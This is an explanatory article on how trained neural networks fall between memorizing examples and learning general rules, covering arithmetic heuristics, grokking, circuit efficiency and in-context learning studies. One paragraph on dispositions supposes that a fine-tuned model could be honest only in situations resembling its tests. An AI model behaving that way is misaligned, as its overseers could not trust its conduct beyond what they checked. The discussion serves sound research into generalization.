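# Between memorization and algorithm: partial generalization in trained neural networks

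## What lies between memorizing examples and learning the rule?

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A training procedure runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between its outputs and the right answers. A network that gets every training example right may have memorized them, storing each one separately. Or it may have learned a general rule, or algorithm, that gives the right answer on every input of the task, including inputs that weren't in the training examples. Many trained networks fit neither description and show partial generalization, which means they handle a good share of new inputs correctly and fail on the rest.

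Suppose a developer wants a network that adds two-digit numbers. There are 8,100 possible sums, counting 47 + 38 and 38 + 47 separately. The developer randomly picks half of them as training data and keeps the other half as test data to check the result. Because the split is random, the test sums are in-distribution, meaning that they resemble the training sums in every general respect. Out-of-distribution inputs differ from the training data in some identifiable way, such as sums of three-digit numbers or sums written in words instead of numerals.

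A lookup table can return 85 for 47 + 38 only if that sum was in the training data. It can contain 47 + 38 and still lack 38 + 47. Column addition, the method children learn at school, goes digit by digit from the right. In 47 + 38, 7 + 8 makes 15, which gives a 5 and a carried 1, and then 4 + 3 + 1 makes 8, so the answer is 85. The same steps work for numbers of any length.

A network can also reach 85 with heuristics, simple learned rules that each fire on some pattern of inputs and favor certain answers. One might fire when a number in the forties is added to a number in the thirties, and favor answers in the eighties. Another might fire when the last digits are 7 and 8, and favor answers that end in 5. Only 85 satisfies both. The size heuristic is right only when the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens in 45 of the 100 ways to combine a number in the forties with one in the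 thirties. For 41 + 32 it still favors the eighties, although the answer is 73. The last-digit heuristic is always right when it fires, but it doesn't fire on 41 + 32, and by itself it doesn't distinguish 85 from 15 or 105.

An in-distribution test easily identifies a lookup table, because the table fails on nearly every sum the developer held out. Such a test is much worse at distinguishing a good set of heuristics from a rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a toy network that sorted pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the positions changed, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to sort by position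 rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in those pictures favored sorting by shape, as the experimenters intended.

Geirhos and colleagues call a solution a "shortcut" if it passes in-distribution tests but fails out-of-distribution ones. One of their examples is a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

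### One scale from stored example to rule

Memorization and the general rule are two ends of a scale of coverage, which is how many inputs a learned piece of the network handles correctly. A heuristic that covers a single input ("for 47 + 38, answer 85") is a stored example, and one that gives the whole answer for every input is the rule. The heuristic for last digits 7 and 8 falls between them, giving the correct final digit for 162 of the 8,100 sums. Fifty-five heuristics of that form, one for each combination of last digits, give the correct final digit of every sum, for numbers of any length, but they don't supply the carry for the next column.

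Some tasks require both memorizing examples and learning a rule. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Memorization-Generalization Continuum in Deep Learning*, give the example of English verbs. Nobody can work out "went" from "go", whereas "kissed" follows from "kiss" by a pattern that thousands of other verbs share. The researchers place each training example on the continuum by the expected accuracy on that example of a network trained without it. Regular verbs score high because the network can learn their pattern from other verbs, while irregular verbs score low.

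A circuit (a part of the network that carries out a particular computation) is usually said to generalize if it improves the score on test data. By this definition, even a circuit that stores a single quotation can generalize. *Dmitry's koan*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a quotation from an obscure genre novel that fans have posted a few dozen times. Copies of it will probably land in both the training data and the test data of a language model, so a circuit that stores it improves the test score. Yet hardly anyone would say that this circuit generalizes as much as one for the conventions of a programming language.

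In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo and his coauthors measured something close to coverage in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They estimated how sharply disturbing each component of the model's weights would raise its average prediction error. That average depends heavily on components that many inputs share and hardly at all on those that serve a few memorized passages. The researchers then deleted the components with the least effect from three of the later layers and tested the model again, a form of ablation (switching off part of a network to see what it contributes).

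After the edit, recitation of memorized text fell to between 3 and 16% of its former accuracy. Arithmetic-heavy math kept 66 to 74%. On a word problem asking for the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Questions about facts kept 74 to 86%, and 93 to 99% when the prompt supplied a text containing the answer. Accuracy barely dropped on the most common kinds of fact in the experiment, but fell by 78% on who runs which company, one of the rarest kinds. Logical reasoning was essentially unchanged, at 95 to 106%.

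The middle position of arithmetic is suggestive, but it has two possible explanations. Merullo and colleagues point out that the model may have memorized the sums themselves, or that exact calculation may need specialized weights that few other tasks use. In the second case, the deleted components could have been part of a working procedure. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) examines how sensitive code-writing models are on different tasks, and also concludes that memorization and generalization form a spectrum with a blurry boundary.

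A single scale hides an important difference, which a commenter on *Dmitry's koan* noticed. A network that combines very general circuits with purely memorized ones can have the same average generality as a network of moderately general ones, but the two should fail differently.

### Three in-between solutions and their errors

Inferring a procedure from its mistakes is an old idea in education. *MalruleLib* (2026), a collection of mathematical misconceptions written as code, traces it to 1978 work by Brown and Burton, who modeled pupils' errors as small edits to a correct method and used the models to predict their next mistakes. For example, a child who writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 is following a rule of adding the numerators and denominators separately. To infer what procedure a network has learned, it is useful to look at where its errors occur.

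In a **mixture**, a memorizing solution and a general rule both contribute to one network's logits, the scores it gives possible answers before converting them to probabilities. Suppose 47 + 38 was in the training data and 47 + 39 was not. For 47 + 38, both parts raise the logit of 85. For 47 + 39, the rule raises the logit of 86, while the memorizing part, which was never trained on this sum, adds more or less arbitrary amounts to various answers. Usually 86 still has the highest logit. When it doesn't, nothing about the digits explains the error, and the network may still answer 46 + 39 or 47 + 40 correctly. A mixture should therefore be perfect on its training data and make scattered errors on unseen inputs.

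The LessWrong essay *Efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons* works through such a case for modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, as on a clock face. It describes the network as a collection of circuits, some of which store one sum each, while others are more complex but improve the answer to every sum. The general circuits achieve more per unit of complexity, but the network learns the memorizing ones first because they are simpler. The essay reports that its author and Nina Panickssery saw this order in experiments, and that when they added noise to the trained weights, the memorizing circuits also failed first.

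The balance between memorizing examples and using the rule can shift during training. Sometimes it shifts so late that test accuracy jumps long after training accuracy has become perfect, which is called grokking. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, influences this balance by favoring solutions that need less total weight. Google's PAIR research group found that, on a small task, a network with too little weight decay never got past memorizing its examples, while one with too much learned nothing.

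When a network mixes memorization with a general rule, the two can share circuits. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined language models that had memorized wrong answers in their training data but still reasoned correctly on clean test cases. The circuits for memorization and reasoning overlapped heavily, and the generalizing circuit appeared to be a subset of the memorizing one. If this holds more widely, removing the memorization might also damage the rule.

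A **bag of heuristics** is a collection of many heuristics with no general rule among them. Each heuristic adds a little to the logits of certain answers, and the network gives the answer with the highest total. If each heuristic adds one point, then for 47 + 38 a size heuristic adds a point to every number from 80 to 89, a last-digit heuristic adds one to every number that ends in 5, and the network answers 85. For 41 + 32, the same size heuristic again adds a point to every number from 80 to 89, a heuristic for last digits 1 and 2 adds one to every number that ends in 3, and the network answers 83, which is ten too high. Unless another heuristic corrects it, the same error occurs for all 55 combinations of a number in the forties and one in the thirties whose last digits do not carry. Errors therefore depend on patterns in the input, and anyone who knows the heuristics can predict which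 sums the network will get wrong.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes the arithmetic of several language models as such a bag, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a pairing of rough size and exact last digit much like the one above. *Close enough?* (2026) found errors with the expected kind of structure when Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, multiplied two-digit numbers. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When the tens digit was wrong, it still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, against 44.4% by chance.

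A single heuristic can produce a specific pattern of errors. Language models write numbers from left to right, so they must choose the first digit before writing the later ones. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) hypothesizes that they check only one digit ahead for a carry. That is enough for 47 + 38, because 7 + 8 carries, but not for 347 + 258, where the tens add up to 9 and the hundreds digit is 5 or 6 depending on whether the units carry. If the hypothesis is right, mistakes should cluster where a column's sum is at the edge of a carry. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) calls mistakes of this type "close carry" errors. An example is answering 10 + 19 with a number in the thirties, when the last digits add up to 9, one short of a carry.

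A **limited-scope rule** is a correct procedure that the network applies only to some inputs, formats, lengths or facts. For example, a network might use column addition for numbers of up to two digits and do something else for longer ones. It would get 47 + 38 right but fail on 147 + 38. Another network might add numerals but fail on "forty-seven plus thirty-eight". Within its scope, the rule works whatever the digits are and whether or not the sum was in the training data. If the scope ends where the training data ends, an in-distribution test will not reveal the limit.

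*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives indirect evidence that a model's method can depend on the length of the numbers it is given. The paper proposes a formula for how accuracy falls as numbers get longer, assuming that a model uses the same method at every length. On addition, the formula fitted Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro, whose errors were erratic. When the prompt spelled out a digit-by-digit procedure, the formula fitted Gemini Pro too. The paper suggests that, without that prompt, Gemini Pro may use different algorithms for different lengths.

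Real networks may not fit neatly into these categories. Addition with a one-digit lookahead is a nearly complete procedure that fails on some inputs, so it could reasonably be classed as a heuristic or as a procedure with limited scope. Several hundred overlapping heuristics might also produce errors so finely patterned that they look scattered to anyone who doesn't know what pattern to look for.

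### Why this matters for dispositions

Developers also want models to have dispositions (tendencies to act in a certain way across situations), such as honesty. They often instill them by fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. But they can train and test the model in only some of the situations it will later meet. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) argues that a heuristic that complies with the developers' wishes on most training inputs can be much simpler than the behavior they intended, and that training may settle on the heuristic for that reason. A model that is honest in every test could be honest generally, or only in situations that resemble the tests. The arithmetic case illustrates the second possibility but is not evidence of how often it occurs.

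## Can a network stop partway between memorizing and generalizing?

In small experiments, a network can stop partway, but it rarely does, and some networks that seem to have stopped may still be generalizing slowly. Most of the evidence comes from work on grokking, a late jump in test accuracy. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered the effect while training small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables (*Grokking*, 2022).

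One of the tables was division modulo 97, in which results wrap around at 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols themselves did not show that 5 comes after 4. The network trained on half the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half improved very little until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only after close to a million steps.

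The wait before a network generalized depended heavily on the amount of data. For a table of permutations, when the network saw 25 to 30% of the entries, removing one percent of the data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. On some tables, the networks never generalized in the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they memorized whatever share of the table they saw, up to 95%, without generalizing to the rest.

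### A learned rule for addition modulo 113

A jump in accuracy doesn't show what changed inside the network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what changed in a network learning addition modulo 113, where 70 + 60 gives 17 because 130 is 17 more than 113. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it grokked after roughly 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

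The rule it learned treats numbers as angles. Picture a clock face with 113 positions instead of 12. At frequency 1, the number 70 sits at position 70. At frequency 14, each increase of 1 moves the hand 14 positions, so the numbers are spread around the same circle in a different order. For a frequency k, write w for the angle 2πk/113. The network then computes the answer to a + b in four steps:

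1. It converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on the circle, and does the same for b.
2. It combines the two points into one for the sum, using the school identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)) by another identity of the same kind. This value is 1, the highest possible, when c is the right answer.
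4. It repeats this at several frequencies and adds up the results to get the logit of c.

Step 4 is necessary because a single frequency separates some answers very poorly. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 70 + 60, the right answer, 17, scores 1 at all five, for a total of 5 if the frequencies are weighted equally. The wrong answer 25 scores almost as high at frequency 14, with 0.998. But it scores 0.99 at frequency 42, 0.82 at 41, −0.42 at 52 and −0.99 at 35, so its total is 1.4.

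A weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else cut the loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues used the same two operations to measure the network's progress during training. The "restricted loss" is the network's error when only the five key frequencies remain in its logits, so it falls as the rule develops. The "excluded loss" is the error on the training examples when those five frequencies are removed. While it stays low, the network can get its training examples right without the rule.

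Training went through three phases. Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorized, and excluded loss fell along with ordinary training loss. From then until epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which means the network gradually relied less on stored examples and more on the rule. Ordinary training and test loss hardly moved during those 8,000 epochs. In the final phase, up to epoch 14,000, the weights shrank sharply as weight decay removed what was left of the memorization, and test loss suddenly dropped.

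The network combined memorization with the general rule for most of its training, though its test scores barely reflected this. It had learned the rule well before the scores jumped, but on unseen sums the memorizing part still raised the logits of wrong answers enough to outweigh the rule.

### Why more data favors the rule

This still leaves open why training should replace one solution with another when both already give perfect training accuracy. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, answer that the two have different costs. The quantity that training reduces is

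total loss = prediction error + α × ½ × (sum of squared weights),

where α sets the strength of weight decay. Once a network gives the right answers, it can reduce the prediction error further by making them more confident, which means larger logits. Larger logits usually take larger weights, and these increase the second term. A circuit is efficient, in the paper's sense, if it produces large logits from small weights. Training can therefore lower the total by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

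Memorization becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because each new example is one more thing to store and the memorizing circuit needs more weight to keep its logits equally large. The rule stays equally efficient because it already gives the right answer for new examples. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that storing each example adds 1 unit of penalty and that the rule has a fixed penalty of 1,000 units. Memorizing then has the lower penalty with 300 examples, and the rule does with 3,000. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size.

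To check the premise, the researchers trained networks on random answers, which can only be memorized, and compared them with networks whose logits came almost entirely from the trigonometric rule. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while the networks using the trigonometric rule did not.

In a simulation with two hand-built lookup tables, one representing a memorizing circuit and the other a general circuit, grokking appeared only when the general circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn. Test performance improved without delay when the general circuit was more efficient but equally quick to learn, and never improved when it was less efficient.

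### Networks that went back, and networks that stopped

If efficiency decides the outcome, then a network that has learned the rule should lose it when trained further on a small enough dataset. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on the complete table for addition modulo 113 and then continuing on only part of it. Below a certain dataset size, test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero, which they call ungrokking. The drop came at the same size whatever the strength of weight decay. They had predicted this because the strength of weight decay doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but these networks forgot the rule while training on a subset of the data they had already learned.

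Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and the theory allows two outcomes. Training might settle on one circuit, or on a mixture with middling test accuracy, which the paper calls semi-grokking. Semi-grokking is hard to produce on purpose because the critical size varies with the random starting weights (set by a "seed"), and a slight change in the balance between the circuits changes accuracy a lot. Varma and colleagues therefore trained networks from 10 seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the typical critical size, so that some runs would, by chance, have two circuits that were about equally efficient.

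At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended partway, including one at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or paused at several levels, before generalizing perfectly.

Even the six may not have stopped permanently. Varma and colleagues guess that with more training, many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalized fully, and many of those that never generalized would have done so partially. They also suspect that each plateau ends when training strengthens a new general circuit that is more efficient than the earlier ones but takes longer to learn. If so, some plateaus are stages in learning a series of better rules, rather than a fixed balance between memorization and one rule. The experiment covered only modular addition, although ungrokking also occurred on other tasks.

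The explanation also assumes that circuits fall into two clusters, one that memorizes and one that generalizes, with none in between. The transition is sharp because of that gap. The paper predicts that more realistic models will have many families of circuits with widely varying speeds and efficiencies. A language model's heuristics for arithmetic, each right for part of the task, would fall in the gap, so a language model could well spend far more of its training partway between memorizing and generalizing than these networks did.

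### Memorized errors beside a working rule

A more durable mixture appears when the training data contain mistakes. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on modular addition after replacing some of the training answers with random ones. In runs with 35% of the answers replaced, networks trained without weight decay or any similar penalty reached close to 100% accuracy on both the training data and the test data. They had memorized the false answers and still applied the rule correctly to new sums.

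The researchers could separate the two parts by deleting neurons (single units of the network). The circle-based rule requires weights that rise and fall regularly from one number to the next, so they scored each neuron by how regular its weights were. When they deleted the least regular neurons first, the network lost its false sums but kept its accuracy on the test data. When they deleted the most regular ones first, it lost the rule and kept the false sums.

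With weight decay added, the networks first grokked with all the false sums still memorized. They later dropped the false sums, which lowered training accuracy to about 65% while test accuracy stayed at 100%. For the corrupted examples, they now gave the true answer instead of the one in their training data. Under some settings, a network dropped only some of its false sums.

An ordinary test on unseen inputs would have missed the memorizing part, because that part affected only inputs from the training data. A network that mixes memorizing and generalizing can therefore score anywhere from near zero to near 100% on unseen inputs, depending on how strongly its memorizing part affects them. But the clean separation may be specific to small networks, since *Reason to Rote* found heavily overlapping circuits in language models.

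### How a rule can consist of heuristics

Modular addition networks, which look like the clearest case of a learned algorithm, don't all learn the same one. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks much like Nanda's, trained on the same data, can learn a different procedure. They call the angle-adding method the Clock and the alternative the Pizza.

A Pizza network also places numbers on circles, but it averages the two points instead of adding the angles. On an ordinary clock face, 2 and 4 add up to 6, as do 1 and 5, and the midpoint of each pair lies in the direction of 3. The midpoint between 8 and 10, which also add up to 6 on a clock, lies in the opposite direction, on the same line through the center. The network can therefore determine the sum from the line on which the midpoint falls.

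The method breaks down when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the center of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. In the formula for the logits,

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)),

the second factor is the same as in the Clock, while the first shrinks toward zero as a and b approach opposite positions. Zhong and colleagues worked modulo 59, an odd number, so no two positions were exactly opposite, but near-opposite pairs still gave a weak signal. When they cut a trained Pizza network down to a single circle, it got 32.8% of all sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%. Each circle arranges the numbers differently, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one is usually closer together on another.

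Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found a further correction in such networks. The networks also use a second frequency for each main one, twice as high, which compensates on the input pairs where the main one fails. The paper also shows how the neurons produce the cosines. Each neuron contributes only something like one rectangle under a curve, and the total area approximates the value that the formula requires.

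McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one strategy. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result in number theory that can identify a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it could be any of thirteen numbers. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. In the trained networks, each first-layer neuron fires when the answer is in a group of numbers that lie close together on the circle for that neuron's frequency. Unlike exact remainders, these groups have soft edges, and the network finds the answer where groups from several frequencies overlap. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The researchers confirmed the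 pattern in networks with one to four layers.

A neuron that fires on a group of inputs and favors a group of answers is a heuristic by any ordinary definition. Several hundred of them together give the right answer to every sum in the table, as a general rule would. The difference between a bag of heuristics and an algorithm therefore depends on whether the combined outputs leave gaps, not on the individual heuristics. A single Pizza circle leaves large, predictable gaps, and several circles together close them. This is relatively easy when the table has only 3,481 entries and the same few frequencies work for all of them. Ordinary addition has no largest number, so heuristics that only cover certain ranges can never close every gap.

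### Stopping or just slow

Whether a plateau is an end point or a pause depends on what drives the rest of the transition. Several studies from 2026 measure this, and most of them point to the slow shrinking of the weights. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose that the delay between memorizing and generalizing is proportional to

1 / (learning rate × weight decay) × log(M / G),

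where the learning rate is the size of each training step, M is the sum of squared weights when the network has just memorized its data, and G is the same sum after grokking. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a fixed percentage at each step, so the delay is the time they take to get from M down to G. Halving the weight decay should double the wait. The predicted pattern held across 293 runs. The exceptions also fitted, since on a task where the weights grew after memorization, all 15 runs generalized without any delay.

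Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives a similar dependence exactly for linear models. Some changes to the weights don't affect any training prediction, so only weight decay moves the network in those directions. Kim also found the predicted timing in modular addition. The exact proportions are less settled. In the 297 grokked runs of *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), halving the weight decay lengthened the wait by a factor of about 1.6 rather than 2, and the share of the data used for training had a steeper effect than either weight decay or learning rate.

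In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), freezing either the total size of the weights or the weight decay prevented grokking in all six runs, while all three unaltered runs grokked. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, suggest that such freezing may only make grokking very slow. They held the total size of the weights fixed throughout training, at levels from 15% below to 30% above the size at which the network normally grokked. The network grokked at every level, but the median wait rose from 1,492 steps at the lowest to 27,925 at the highest. No run at the highest level had grokked by step 20,000, so an experiment that ended then would have counted them all as failures.

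Weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Nanda's networks didn't grok without it or a similar penalty, but Power and colleagues used none in the million-step run that made grokking famous. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which delayed generalization can persist without weight decay. Varma and colleagues regard such cases as a sign that their theory is incomplete and speculate that the training procedure is mildly biased toward efficient circuits.

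Some networks stop partway because the training data don't determine the remaining answers, and training longer can't fix this. Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, used addition modulo 10, a table so small that the best achievable test accuracy can be calculated exactly. If the training data leave out a whole row of the table, so that one digit never appears in one of the two positions, the network can't learn what that digit's symbol means there. Leaving out one row lowered the ceiling on test accuracy to 71%, and leaving out three lowered it to 14%. None of 144 runs significantly exceeded its ceiling. In such cases, even a network that had learned everything in the training examples would get a low score.

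### How far the toy results reach

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic tables. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. The long delay therefore looks like a product of particular training conditions rather than a necessary stage of learning.

Language models train under very different conditions. In pretraining, their first and longest stage, they learn to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of which they see only once or a few times, so there is no fixed set of examples to master before generalizing. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked for a comparable delay in learning grammar. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond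 is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The researchers then separated the pairs by whether their critical phrase (here "this sketch" or "this sketches") appeared word for word in the training text.

For five grammatical phenomena, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases first and on the unfamiliar ones 100 to 900 steps later, in runs of 2,000 steps. The smaller and larger models generally showed the same order. Random splits of the same sizes didn't reproduce the lag. For a while, then, these models generalized partially. They handled a phrase such as "this sketch" better if those exact words had appeared in their training data, though the gap narrowed as training went on.

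The comparison with grokking is loose, however. The models may have seen the same grammatical rule in many other phrases, in which case only the wording of the unfamiliar group was new. Phrases that occur in web text probably also contain more common words, which a model learns earlier, and random splits don't control for that. The selection of phenomena also matters. The researchers started from 67 sets of sentence pairs, kept only those in which a delay could be measured, and dropped one eligible set because it showed no lag. They also excluded four sets because accuracy on the unfamiliar phrases never reached 80%. Those four are the most likely to show a model stuck partway, but 2,000 steps are too few to distinguish a stuck model from a slow one.

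Ootani repeated the experiments with networks of 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters. The ceilings held at every size, and networks still grokked later when the same symbol stood for different numbers in the two positions. The effect of weight decay varied more with size. At the weakest setting, 10 of 12 networks grokked at the smallest size, but only 1 of 12 did at the largest size in the same number of epochs. All of these experiments used tables of about a hundred entries.

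There are also reasons to be cautious about the mechanism. When Truong, Doan and colleagues added layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, the link between the size of the weights and the delay changed. Most language models include some form of layer normalization. Nanda and colleagues note that their two measures took a lot of manual work to find and apply only to small networks on one task. A jump in accuracy also doesn't guarantee a new way of reasoning. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that, on questions that combine two facts, models follow the same internal paths whether or not they have grokked.

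## What decides which kind of solution training produces?

The kind of solution training produces depends on how varied the training data are, how long training lasts and how large the network is. Researchers have studied these effects most thoroughly in small experiments on in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. They train a transformer on a fixed collection of related tasks, then test it on tasks outside that collection.

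*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) used urns of colored balls as one such collection. Each urn had its own random mix of colors. To make a training sequence, the researchers picked an urn and drew balls from it, returning each ball before the next draw, and the transformer learned to predict the next color. It almost never saw the same sequence twice, so storing sequences would not have helped, but it could store each urn's color mix. Memorization in these experiments therefore means storing whole tasks, and a network that memorizes can still predict new sequences from familiar urns.

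Suppose every ball is red or blue, and training used two urns, A with 80% red balls and B with 30%. A new sequence of ten draws contains five reds.

The **memorizing predictor** gives the best possible prediction assuming that the balls come from one of the training urns. It weights each urn by the probability that it would produce the draws so far. Urn A produces this sequence with probability 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵ and urn B with probability 0.3⁵ × 0.7⁵, which is 3.9 times as high. The weights are therefore 20% for A and 80% for B, so the predicted chance of red is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40.

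The **generalizing predictor** gives the best possible prediction assuming the urn could have any mix of colors. It uses only the draws, not the training urns. With two colors, the predicted chance of red is (red draws + 1) / (all draws + 2), which here is 6/12, or 0.50.

If the balls come from a new urn that is half red, the memorizing predictor gets worse with more draws. After 100 draws with 50 reds, it puts nearly all its weight on urn B and predicts a 0.30 chance of red. On the training urns, however, the memorizing predictor is more accurate on average, because a few draws are often enough to identify the right urn. Training optimizes accuracy only on the training urns, so a network that reached the lowest possible training loss would memorize them. This leaves unexplained why networks sometimes learn a different solution.

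### How many tasks it takes

The variety of tasks in the training data partly decides which kind of solution a network learns. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) gave each task a hidden formula, which multiplied eight input numbers by eight fixed coefficients and added up the results, with some random noise. A prompt contained up to 16 sets of eight numbers, and the transformer predicted the answer for each set from the worked examples before it.

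With up to about 64 formulas in the training collection, the transformer performed like the memorizing predictor. With 1,024, it beat the memorizing predictor on new formulas but did not match the generalizing one. Training on more sequences per formula moved the network toward memorizing when the collection was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 formulas, and toward the generalizing predictor when it was above. A larger dataset can therefore help or hurt generalization, depending on how many different tasks it contains.

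The network didn't need its training collection to contain a close match for every new formula. Doubling the number of coefficients from 8 to 16, and again to 32, only about doubled the threshold each time, although the space of possible formulas grows exponentially with that number. The network also outperformed a blurred version of the memorizing predictor, so imprecise storage of the training formulas doesn't explain its success.

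Training on a wider variety of tasks can make a model less accurate on those tasks. In the experiments of *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), a simple learner with fixed internal features improved on unseen tasks as the collection of training tasks grew, but lost accuracy on the training tasks. A learner that could adapt its features also improved on unseen tasks, mostly without that loss.

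Networks can also have more than two strategies. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on Markov chains, random sequences where each symbol's probability depends only on the symbol before it. Each chain has its own table of these probabilities. A network can retrieve the stored tables that best match the prompt, or it can estimate the probabilities from the prompt alone. It can do either by counting single symbols or pairs of neighbors, which makes four strategies. A weighted average of the four matched the networks' predictions almost perfectly. The researchers fitted the weights on training chains only, but the same weights also predicted how well the networks would do on new chains.

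### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain such shifting weights as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the training data and how complex it is. They describe the network's output as

p × M + (1 − p) × G,

where M and G are the outputs of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The weight p equals 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), which is 0.5 when η is zero and approaches 1 as η grows. The formula for η is

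η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K(M)^β − K(G)^β).

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is the average loss of the generalizing predictor on the training tasks minus that of the memorizing predictor, so it measures how much memorizing improves the fit. K(M) and K(G) are the complexities of the two predictors, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data each one needs. K(M) grows with the number of urns because the memorizing predictor needs the contents of every urn. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

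As an example with invented numbers, suppose γ is 1, α is 0.5, ΔL is 0.1 and the whole complexity term is 10. After 2,500 steps, η is 50 × 0.1 − 10 = −5, and the memorizing predictor has less than 1% of the weight. After 10,000 steps, η is zero and the two predictors have equal weight. After 22,500 steps, η is 5 and the memorizing predictor has more than 99% of the weight. If the generalizing predictor gives red a probability of 0.50 for some prompt and the memorizing predictor gives it 0.40, the network's probability for red would fall from about 0.50 to 0.45 and then to about 0.40.

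Now suppose a larger collection of urns doubles the complexity term to 20. It also covers the range of possible mixes better, which reduces the advantage of memorizing to 0.08. The crossover then comes at 62,500 steps, more than six times as many as before.

The formula, with three constants fitted for each kind of task, accounted for 97% of the variation in the networks' outputs on linear regression, and it also closely matched the outputs on the urn and classification tasks. But Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a compressed file only roughly reflects the complexity of a solution inside a transformer. A good match with the outputs also doesn't show that the network contains two separate parts.

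### Generalizing first, memorizing later

The network in the worked example generalizes for thousands of steps and then memorizes, a pattern researchers call transience. Park and colleagues observed it in a transformer trained on 128 chains. Its error on new chains dropped sharply after about 600 steps and later rose again, but its error on the training chains kept falling, so monitoring only the training chains would not have revealed the change.

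In the urn task, the memorizing predictor stays more accurate on the training urns, so longer training keeps strengthening it. In grokking, by contrast, the network memorizes first and learns the rule later. The rule fits the training data as well as memorization does, so memorizing has no lasting advantage.

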